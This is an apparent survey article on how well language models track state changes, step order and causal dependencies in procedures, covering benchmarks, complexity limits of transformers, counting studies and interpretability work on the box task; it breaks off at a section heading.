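# How well language models track state changes, order and causal dependencies through long procedures

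## What following a procedure requires

A procedure is a series of steps that leads to a goal, such as a recipe, repair guide, laboratory protocol or computer program. People increasingly ask language models to explain procedures, check them or carry them out. To do this well, a model has to understand each instruction and also keep track of the state of everything involved after each step, the order of the steps, and which steps make later ones possible.

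An *entity state* is what is true of a thing at a given point in a procedure, such as where it is, what it contains or what value it holds. *State tracking* means working out the current entity states from a starting description and a sequence of changes. Order describes only whether one step comes before another or overlaps with it in time. A *dependency* is a stronger relation, in which one step must come before another because the later step needs its result. *FABLE* (Pallagani, Aydin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from recipes, travel routes and automated plans, defines a procedural text as a goal, a set of steps and an order over those steps. The order may be a *partial order*, which fixes the sequence of some steps and lets others swap places or happen at the same time.

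### A worked example

One short recipe contains all of this:

> Melt butter in a pan. Meanwhile, whisk eggs in a bowl. After the eggs are whisked, pour them into the pan. Before serving, move the omelette to a plate.

| Point in the recipe | Butter | Eggs | Omelette | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | solid | unbeaten | does not exist | empty |
| After melting | liquid, in the pan | unbeaten | does not exist | empty |
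| After whisking | liquid, in the pan | beaten, in the bowl | does not exist | holds the eggs |
| After pouring | in the pan, under the eggs | beaten, in the pan | does not exist | empty |
| After moving | part of the omelette | part of the omelette | on the plate | empty |
| After serving | part of the omelette | part of the omelette | on the plate, served | empty |

Much of this table has to be inferred. For example, no instruction covers the cooking itself. The omelette appears only in the last sentence, so the reader has to work out that the eggs set in the pan and no longer exist as a separate ingredient. A typical state error is an out-of-date answer. When asked where the eggs are after the pouring step, a model answers that they are in the bowl, which was true one step earlier.

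The recipe uses *ordering connectives*, words or phrases that relate two events in time, such as before, after, once, while or meanwhile. In "Before serving, move the omelette", serving appears first but happens last. The *order of mention*, the order in which events appear in a text, therefore differs here from the order in which they happen. A model that follows the order of mention makes the typical order error of serving the omelette and then moving it to a plate.

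Dependencies rest on what an action needs and what it brings about. Cutting a potato, in an example from Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, has the precondition that the potato is solid and the effect that it is in pieces. Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CaT-BENCH*, a set of questions about recipes, count one step as dependent on another when the earlier step's effects supply a precondition of the later one, or when the later step modifies or adds to those effects. Arrows can represent these relations in a graph:

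```
melt butter ---+
               +--> pour eggs --> move to plate --> serve
whisk eggs ----+
```

Two steps are independent if no path along the arrows leads from one to the other. The five events here form ten pairs, and all but one of these, melting and whisking, have a fixed order. The recipe therefore permits two of the 120 possible orders, and the cook may also melt and whisk at the same time. Whisking first would change the second row of the state table but not the third.

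The arrow from whisking to pouring comes from the word "after" in the recipe, but the arrow from melting to pouring comes from *prior knowledge*. For a model, this means what it learned in training about how the world usually works, in this case that eggs stick to a dry pan. The typical dependency error is to add an arrow that does not exist. For example, a model might wrongly require the butter to melt before the eggs are whisked, because the recipe mentions the butter first.

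### How a transformer reads, and what written steps add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

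A model can easily look up a sentence in a procedure because the whole text stays available, but keeping track of the current state is harder. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. If the state after step three depends on the state after step two, the model has to compute the later state in a higher layer, and a long enough procedure needs more layers than the model has. Some kinds of update allow a shortcut that combines many changes at once, so the limit affects some tasks less than others.

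A *chain of thought* is text in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that sufficiently large models produce such steps when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Each written step becomes input for later steps, so a state that took many layers to compute is then available from the first layer. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as using the context as a form of memory. For example, a model that has written "the eggs are now in the pan" can look that fact up later. *Reasoning models* are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

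Writing out the steps can make a large difference. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 without their reasoning modes. Each prompt gave three people's point scores, followed by three to seven changes. The models gave the right final score 31.7% of the time when they had to reply with only a number, and 88.0% when the prompt asked for written steps.

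### From toy worlds to chat models

Tests of these abilities are older than chat models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, twenty sets of questions about a simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and handle objects. For example, if John has picked up the football and is in the playground, where is the football? Some questions also concern time, such as where an apple was before it reached the kitchen. The simulation tracks the state of every entity, so it can compute the correct answers automatically, but its world is very simple, with a vocabulary of about 150 words.

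*Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) moved to human-written text with ProPara, a set of 488 paragraphs by crowd workers on 183 processes, such as photosynthesis. For each paragraph, annotators filled in a grid with a column for every participant and a row for every point in the process. The omelette table follows that design. The questions cover whether, when and where something comes into existence, moves or disappears. Two neural networks that had done well on bAbI averaged about 26% on ProPara after retraining. The best new system reached 45%, against an estimated human ceiling of 81%. In 37 of 100 errors by that system, the paragraph left a creation or destruction implicit, as the omelette example does when the omelette appears without a cooking step.

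ProPara records only existence and location. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (2020) introduced OpenPI, which covers how-to guides and lets annotators record changes in any attribute, such as a window's transparency going from fogged to partially clear. Other datasets cover cause and time separately. WIQA (2019) asks what would happen to a process if something in it changed, and TORQUE (2020) asks which events in a news item came before or after others. Researchers also annotated recipes as graphs. *Towards Flow Graph Prediction of Open-Domain Procedural Texts* (2023) describes the format, in which nodes are the entities in a recipe and labelled arrows are the relations between them, and two collections that use it, a Japanese one from 2014 and an English one from 2020. Lal and colleagues derived their dependency questions from the English collection, and modern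 tests of recipes and how-to guides build on the same idea.

Chat models trained on much of the internet may also get answers right because they know how such stories usually go, so researchers had to guard against this. Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, gave ChatGPT a room with ten boxes and ten keys and had it list, after a series of steps, which boxes were open and which keys the player held. Some versions replaced words like OPENED with random strings, and some reversed the meanings, so that "true" stood for a box nobody had opened. With ordinary words and meanings, ChatGPT got the full list right in 22% to 36% of cases, depending on how many examples the prompt included. When the meanings were reversed, it never exceeded 10% with ordinary words and reached at most 20% with random strings. The 2023 model evidently relied at least partly on habits from training even when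 the instructions called for something else.

### How tests score the answers

*Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if it agrees completely with the reference. How strict this is depends on how much is graded at once. Suppose a model fills in the omelette row after pouring and gets everything right except the eggs, which it lists as still in the bowl. It scores 75% if each cell is graded separately, but zero if the row is graded as a whole.

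Yang and Ettinger report accuracy for both full lists and individual states. In the setting where ChatGPT got 22% of full lists right, it got 92% of the individual states right. The higher number overstates how well the model tracks changes, because each step in their room changes just two of the twenty states, so repeating the previous step's list would already get 18 right. In the omelette example, copying the starting row into all five later rows would match 8 of 20 cells without reading any instructions. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* includes a baseline of this kind, which ignores every update and answers from the initial state.

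Questions with a few fixed answers, such as "Must step 3 happen before step 5?", call for another measure. For each possible answer, *precision* is the share of the model's uses of that answer that are right, and *recall* is the share of the cases deserving that answer in which the model gives it. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores over all the answers, so a rare answer weighs as much as a common one. Lal and colleagues obtained these figures for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, when it answered without explaining itself:

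| Correct answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the steps depend on each other | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| No, they are independent | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o found nearly all the real dependencies because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Lal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, like most models they tested, used the order of steps in the text as a shortcut, which is the whisking error in the omelette example. On their balanced set, a program that always answered "yes" would be right half the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

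Macro F1 can be calculated in two ways, however. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average precision and recall first and then combine them. With the GPT-4o averages above, this gives about 0.58, while Lal and colleagues report 0.49 for the same answers. Scores from different papers are comparable only if both used the same formula. Even then, the mix of questions affects the scores, because precision for an answer depends on how common that answer is in the test. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes this point about macro F1 in general.

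### What a correct final answer leaves open

A model asked where the omelette is at the end of a recipe can answer "on a plate" from the last sentence alone, or from knowing how people serve omelettes. Storks and colleagues tested whether systems that answer correctly can also identify the evidence for their answers. The systems had to choose the more plausible of two stories, each about five sentences long. In one pair, the implausible story has Ann unplug the telephone and later hear it ring. Systems built on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, language models from around 2020, chose the right story up to 78% of the time. They got the story, the clashing sentences and the physical states behind the clash all right in at most 11% of cases.

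Some tasks can be answered correctly without tracking intermediate states. In one of Hou and colleagues' items, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2, loses 2 and loses 3. Adding up the changes in any order gives 12, so a model could answer without holding Leo's score after the second change. Hou and colleagues note that final answers cannot distinguish a model that maintains states from one that recomputes them, so they added questions about earlier points in the sequence. Evidence from inside the networks suggests that some models do answer without maintaining states. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Kim and Schuster's box task, in which a model must say what a box holds after several moves. They found that CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B gather the relevant facts at the end without updating the boxes along the way.

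A written chain of thought shows a model's steps, but those steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check the individual steps that ten models wrote while answering questions about given passages. Of the chains with at least one step that the passage did not support, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. This figure is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult chains on which automated judges had disagreed. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that in reasoning models only 14.4% of erroneous steps lead to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% are fairly harmless because they are in lines of thought that never feed into the conclusion, often ones the model tried and dropped. In the remaining 6.0%, which are more troubling, the model used the error and still reached the right answer.

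Asking for states partway through a procedure tests tracking more directly than asking for the final result, and even strong models score lower on it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) had models predict what 371 real programs do without running any code. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, gave the correct final output for 93.0% of short runs and 77.0% of longer ones. When asked for the values of several variables partway through the same longer runs, it was right 65.5% of the time. Part of that drop may come from the form of the question, which required several values at once in a fixed format. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google.

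## How much state a model can carry without writing it down

A model that answers without writing out intermediate states has to work out each new state in a later layer than the last. A 60-layer network that applied one change per layer could therefore follow at most 60 dependent changes. To follow more, it would have to combine changes instead of applying them one by one.

Researchers often study this with a version of the cup-shuffling street game. Each move swaps two cups, and the player has to work out where every cup ends up. Mathematicians call a rearrangement of objects a *permutation*, and working out the combined effect of several is *permutation composition*.

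### Five swaps in three rounds

Suppose cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5, and someone makes five swaps:

| Step | Places swapped | Cups in places 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | B C E A D |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | E C B A D |

Each row depends on the one above it. The order of the swaps matters too. If swap 2 came before swap 1, the first three places would hold C, A, B after both swaps instead of B, C, A.

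The grouping of the swaps does not matter, however. A player can work out the joint effect of swaps 3 and 4 without knowing which cups stand where, and apply that effect later. An *associative scan* uses this freedom. It merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until a single instruction remains:

```
swap 1 --+
         +--> 2 3 1 4 5 --+
swap 2 --+                |
                          +--> 2 3 5 1 4 --+
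swap 3 --+                |                |
         +--> 1 2 5 3 4 --+                +--> 5 3 2 1 4
swap 4 --+                                 |

|
swap 5 ------------------------------------+
```

Each list gives the place that each cup came from, for the cups in places 1 to 5 in order. For example, swaps 3 and 4 move the cup in place 3 to place 4, so their list has a 3 in fourth position. The list for swaps 1 and 2 shows that this cup started in place 1, so the merged list has a 1 in fourth position. The final list, 5 3 2 1 4, gives the order E, C, B, A, D, which matches the table.

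Five swaps take three rounds instead of five steps. Each round halves the number of instructions, so the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, rounded up. That means 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Attention suits this method because it can fetch information from any earlier point in the text. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't fit them all once the procedure is long enough.

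### The complexity argument

Complexity theory can show whether a cleverer method might need only a fixed number of layers. It sorts problems by the kind of circuit that can solve them. A circuit in the class TC0 has the same number of layers for any input length. Its number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, and each gate can test whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. A circuit in the class NC1 has simpler gates with two inputs each, but its number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the scan.

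According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the StateBench test, a transformer that answers in one pass falls within TC0, even in a mathematical model that lets its numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. The cup game with five cups is the *S5 word problem*, where S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) notes that tracking permutations of five or more objects is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve this problem for sequences of every length, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

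Rearrangements of up to four objects break down into stages that need only overwriting and counting in cycles, both of which TC0 circuits can do, but rearrangements of five objects do not break down in this way.

The argument rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. It was still open in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* assumed it. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP that month did not settle it, because that result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent of a matrix (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Direct work on threshold circuits is far from a proof. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved that two-layer threshold circuits need roughly n^2.5 gates to compute a certain function of n input bits. The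 previous bound, below n², had stood for a decade. A proof of the conjecture would have to show, for a much easier function, that no fixed power of n gates is enough at any fixed depth. If the conjecture is false, a fixed-depth circuit for the cup game exists, but training might not find it.

Writing out the full arrangement after each swap avoids the limit, because the model then applies only one swap at a time and its computation grows with the length of the answer. However, the model can make an error at each step it writes.

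The argument concerns sequences of any length, so it does not predict where a particular model will fail. If each round of the scan took five layers, a 60-layer model could run 12 rounds, enough for about 4,000 swaps. Real models fail much earlier than that, so the immediate cause of failure must be the methods they learned in training.

### Which changes are hard

Cup swaps are the hardest of four kinds of change that StateBench separates. Its examples come from programming:

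| Kind of change | Example | What the final value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | the only assignment |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the last assignment |
| Update from own value | `x = x + 3` | every update to x |
| Swap or copy | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | updates to other variables too |

Many steps in ordinary procedures overwrite the earlier state. After "pour the eggs into the pan", it no longer matters where the eggs were, so a model can find the last sentence that moved them and ignore the rest. This shortcut fails for swaps, because what each place holds afterward depends on what the other held before.

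The researchers first trained small models, with 275 million parameters, on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite problems at the trained lengths but lost accuracy on longer ones. They never fully learned the swap problems, even at the trained lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state forward from token to token, learned all four kinds of problem and kept perfect accuracy at every length on all but the swap problems. On those, its best version stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the trained length.

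The same benchmark tests four commercial models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems, but they fell to chance on self-updates and swaps when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because these are reasoning models, the result does not isolate what they can do without writing out intermediate steps. It does suggest that self-updates and swaps remain hard in very long inputs, even for models much stronger than those in most controlled studies.

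The hard kinds also seem to occur in real programs. The researchers took Python functions from CruxEval, a set of code-reading questions, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The functions tended to have either few such steps or, like swap problems, a great many.

### What transformers learn when trained on swaps

Li and colleagues trained or fine-tuned transformers to compose permutations, then examined how they did it. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the associative scan. The other first computes *parity*, which is whether an arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach, and then uses a scan to choose among the arrangements with that parity. Parity is easy to compute because the order of the swaps does not affect it. In the example above, five swaps must lead to an odd arrangement, which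 rules out 60 of the 120 possibilities and leaves the scan to choose among the other 60.

Models that learned the plain scan tended to learn faster and generalise better. Training a model first on a related task that encouraged or discouraged the parity shortcut could also push it towards either method.

Transformers failed on swaps in StateBench, and a likely reason their results differ from these is the feedback during training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, the models predict the state after every permutation, so training corrects each intermediate result. The StateBench models learned from whole sequences, each followed by its final state. Neither experiment establishes that chat models, which train mostly on ordinary text, carry out a scan when given a shuffling problem.

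### Three small worlds

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested chat models directly, without special training. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar built three simulated worlds:

- In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap positions. The model has to say whether one person is to the left or right of another.
- In HandSwap, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap what they hold. The model has to say what one of them holds at the end.
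- In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. The model has to say whether one light is on.

Each test had 50 sequences of ten changes, with a question after every change. The models date from 2023 and 2024. In HandSwap, where guessing gives about 33%, they scored as follows:

| Model | Asked to write reasoning? | After 1 swap | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
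| GPT-3.5 | no | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | no | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | no | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3 70B tracked one swap perfectly without written steps but was at chance by the third. Three objects are too few for the complexity argument to apply, and two or three swaps need only two rounds of a scan, so transformers can in principle handle much harder cases than this. GPT-3.5 gained little from written reasoning because the steps it wrote were unreliable.

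GPT-4o evidently wrote out steps whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, so its scores are not evidence of excellent silent tracking. The correlation between the length of its answers and the number of state changes was 0.85 without a request for reasoning and 0.91 with one. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.79 when the prompt asked for reasoning.

Lights was easier for Llama 3 70B, which got 88% after five changes without written reasoning, compared with 32% in HandSwap. A good explanation is that every switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its earlier state, so the model needs only the last relevant press. Guessing also does better in Lights, at about 50%, but that accounts for only part of the gap. The models also did better in a variant where people moved along the line by a number of units instead of swapping, because they could add up one person's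 moves, for example 5 + 3 − 2, without following everyone else.

The way the researchers chose questions also affected accuracy, which did not fall when they increased the number of people in LinearWorld from three to five. With more people, a random question was more often about two people whose relative position had not changed, so a model could answer from the starting line-up.

Hou and colleagues later tested two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tracking running scores and found a similar gap between answers with and without written working.

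### Counting identical items

Counting requires the simplest state update, adding one. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested 126 model variants by asking for the exact number of items in strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", without tools. Each test started with 16 strings of random length around 32. If the average error stayed below 5%, the test moved on to longer strings. Otherwise, it narrowed the search between the longest length passed and the shortest failed. The models counted exactly up to some limit, then abruptly began making errors. Many wrong answers were round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away.

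A larger version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), covers 205 models and tests every length from one upwards. It defines a model's *counting capacity* as the length up to which the model's answers are exact more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Some results with reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
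|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 36 | 121 |

Capacity did not rise steadily with newer releases, as the Claude rows show. Two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences mean little. The median capacity of models released in 2026 was 56, compared with 35 for the four 2023 models tested. Over the same period, the median amount of text a model could accept grew about eightyfold, to a million tokens. The study does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

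Reasoning barely helped in general. Across the 77 models that the researchers could test with and without it, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models reached the output limit before they clearly lost count. When the researchers raised the limit fourfold for those models, the median gain across all 77 rose from zero to one item. The DeepSeek figure of 121 comes from this second run.

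The finer data also show that accuracy falls more gradually, and errors are less random, than a sudden collapse into guessing would imply. In the ten models that the researchers retested, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of about a tenth of the model's capacity. Some wrong answers were round numbers that the model tended to repeat, and others were the correct count minus a fixed amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and its last digit was usually right.

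The researchers examined the internal activations of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A *probe*, a simple classifier or formula fitted to these activations, could read off the count at every depth tested. Beyond a model's limit, the reading from an early layer still rose with the true count, while the reading from the last layer fell. Some information about the count therefore remained in the network but did not reach the answer. The researchers also replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from a string of a different length. In 10 of 13 test cases, gpt-oss-20b then continued from the other string's count. So at least this model seems to carry a running total, unlike the models in Tang and colleagues' box task, which gather facts only at the end.

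### Do models follow rules?

The first version of Dai and Fan's paper described counting as the use of a limited supply of internal states, like counting on fingers, and said that once these run out "the illusion of rule following disappears". The choice of symbols matters a lot, which supports this view, since a general rule for adding one should work equally well for any item and separator. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

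A model that can count only so far silently may still be able to follow rules. A person counting 600 identical marks without touching the page might also lose track, and would do much better with a pencil. A model that can number the items or run code faces a different task from the one in the study, and three further experiments by Dai and Fan help show how different the tasks are.

Three reasoning models were given sequences in which every step was distinct, so that a written note could refer to a particular step. The tasks included adding up a list of positive and negative numbers and following a chain of words in which each pointed to the next. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, was accurate on lists of 320 additions, the longest tested, and followed chains of about 300 links. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, applied 320 transitions of a small state machine with 97%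 accuracy. These models can apply a rule hundreds of times in a row when they can write down the current value and find their place again. This is strong evidence against the general form of the original claim.

The failure of written reasoning on identical items needs a different explanation. A reasoning model can number the items in its chain of thought, but it has to copy them out to do so, and nothing in the original string marks the item it has reached. The researchers read 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 125 of them the model's list stopped at a round total, and in 96 it ran past the true end. One model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual string. In such cases the model adds one correctly at each step, but it is counting its own list instead of the input. If the items were already numbered in the input,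 the task would become a lookup, and all three models answered lookup questions correctly for tables of up to 1,000 entries.

A one-line program can count any string exactly if it receives the right string. In a test of whether models can supply that string, two models copied the sequence into a tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to about 420 items, then left out whole blocks. Claude Sonnet 5 managed about 448, then repeated material. A model that retypes its data into a program can therefore still get the wrong answer beyond a few hundred identical items. Having the program read the data from a file avoids this problem.

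The later version of the study drops the claim that models do not follow rules. It proposes instead that counting measures *task modeling*, the ability to keep a running summary that changes at every step and that no single token records. Models that count further also tend to complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an independent evaluation group. The correlation was 0.74 after allowing for general capability, but it rests on 24 models, and the researchers found it by searching through 66 benchmarks. They say they have not shown that good counting is either necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

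Their own version of the cup game separates silent and written tracking more clearly. It has four objects, and each swap in the history names the objects involved, so a model can reread the text and rebuild the state. With reasoning switched on, 12 of 13 models could follow more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6. Counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07 in the same comparison. When Gemma 4 26B had to answer immediately, it lost track from three swaps onward, although it could still report the last swap correctly.

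## What happens inside a model when objects are put, moved and removed

Most procedures involve simpler changes than cup swaps. A cook or mechanic puts things into places, takes them out and moves them elsewhere, and each thing is usually named. The box task describes these changes in plain English, and researchers use it to study both whether a model's answer is right and how the model reaches it.

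### The box task

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the task in 2023. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, gives up to twelve operations and then asks what is in a box. A smaller version with three boxes might read:

> The spoon is in Box 0. The candle is in Box 1. The bell and the rope are in Box 2. Put the map into Box 1. Remove the rope from Box 2. Move the spoon from Box 0 to Box 1. What does Box 1 contain?

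| Point in the text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | spoon | candle | bell, rope |
| After putting in the map | spoon | candle, map | bell, rope |
| After removing the rope | spoon | candle, map | bell |
| After moving the spoon | empty | candle, map, spoon | bell |

The correct answer is the candle, the map and the spoon, in any order. Two of the three operations changed Box 1. If none had, a model could answer by copying from the opening list, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the queried box.

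Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, report Kim and Schuster's finding that early models trained on text alone failed entirely at tracking objects, even with 175 billion parameters. The ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of code. The 2024 study found a similar pattern in open models, where reliable tracking appeared at 13 billion parameters after training on an extra 500 billion tokens of code, and at 7 billion parameters only after 2 trillion. Code probably helps because programs assign new values to named variables line after line, but the comparison does not establish which feature of code is responsible.

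The box format accounts for some of the difficulty. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and asked where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. Human readers had 40 seconds per story, and their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest ones they saw. Even a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched human accuracy when scored only on whether it gave the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one.

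Their question is also easier than asking what a box contains, because each move of an object overwrites the one before. To list a box's contents, a model has to combine every sentence in which something was put in and leave out whatever was later taken away.

### Gathering the facts at the end

A model could solve a box problem in two ways. It could update a record of all seven boxes after every operation, or it could wait until the question names a box and then work out only that box's contents. Tang and colleagues tested these two possibilities in CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model with extra training on code, and in Llama-3.1-70B from 2024. Their prompts ended with words like "Box 1 contains the", so the next word had to be an object. They trained probes on the network's activations at that final "the".

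One set of probes had to pick the box that held each of the 100 objects in the dataset, or "none". Another set only had to decide whether each object was in the box that the question named. The researchers scored both sets only on the objects that the prompt mentioned, because "none" is trivially right for all the others.

In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the full record stayed below 0.3 (guessing gives about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). Probes that only had to detect whether the prompt mentioned an object also did well. The network therefore holds information about everything in the prompt at that point, but does not sort it by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

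The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates how well the probes do, because most objects in a prompt are in other boxes and "no" is usually the right answer. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there.

A model might also keep a running record somewhere other than the last word, so Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers inside each operation, where a model could store what the box now holds. The probes found only 29% of the objects actually in the box for CodeLlama-13B and 51% for Llama-3.1-70B, and about 85% of the objects they reported were wrong for both models. Simple probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this does not rule out a running record. But the probes did find the queried box's contents at the end of the prompt, which makes a hidden record less likely.

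After reading the question, the model seems to combine all the relevant operations at about the same depth. If it went through them in order, one group of layers at a time, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the researchers found no such sequence. The small transformers trained on permutations, by contrast, learned an associative scan. Tang and colleagues suspect the wording explains the difference. Box operations name their objects, so a model can collect the names without working out what the box held in between.

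### How a put object reaches the answer

Attention in each layer consists of many separate units called *heads*, each of which copies a particular kind of information from earlier tokens. To find the heads that matter, Tang and colleagues ran CodeLlama-13B on a prompt and on a copy with different objects. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Four groups of heads do most of the work when the prompt contains "Put the map into Box 1" and asks about Box 1:

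1. In early layers, heads at the box number in the "put" sentence pick up the map's position in the text.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention of Box 1 and collect that position.
3. Heads at the last word of the prompt take the position from the box number in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the last word go to that position and raise the score of the word they find there, "map".

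Here the network passes along a position instead of the word "map". In another experiment, the researchers took activations from a prompt with different objects in a different order and inserted them at the last word of the original prompt. The model then answered with the object from the original prompt that stood at the position taken from the other prompt.

The model retrieves objects from the opening list by the same four steps, but partly through different attention heads. The routes for original and added objects appear to interfere. When a box held both an original and an added object, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was correct 91% of the time, but the model gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It often listed only the original objects or only the new ones.

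### A removal tag without a box

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer shows it only by omitting the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared how the model ranked that object among possible next words with and without the removal sentence. The object ranked lower when the sentence was included. It also dropped, but by less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

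They then trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to classify the object as never in the box, in it now, or removed from it. The probes could detect a removal at both the object's name and the box number, and did better at the box number. To find out which of these signals the model uses, the researchers erased the part of the activations that the probes relied on. Erasing it at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer, but erasing it at the box number did not.

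The important signal is therefore a tag on the object. In the worked example, this tag marks the rope as removed without recording that it was in Box 2. The standard box task can't reveal this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box, and once removed it is no longer in any box. Moving an object seems to combine a removal tag on the object with a marker at the number of its new box.

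The model has a more precise signal at the box number but doesn't use it for removals, possibly because the signal fades. As the list of sentences grew, the probes became steadily less accurate at the box number, while the tag at the object's name stayed readable. Tang and colleagues suggest that this fading also helps explain why written steps improve tracking, since each step shortens the stretch of text over which a signal has to last.

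Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models examined showed the same drop in ranking for objects removed from other boxes. These include Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which were not trained on code, so code training is probably not the cause.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

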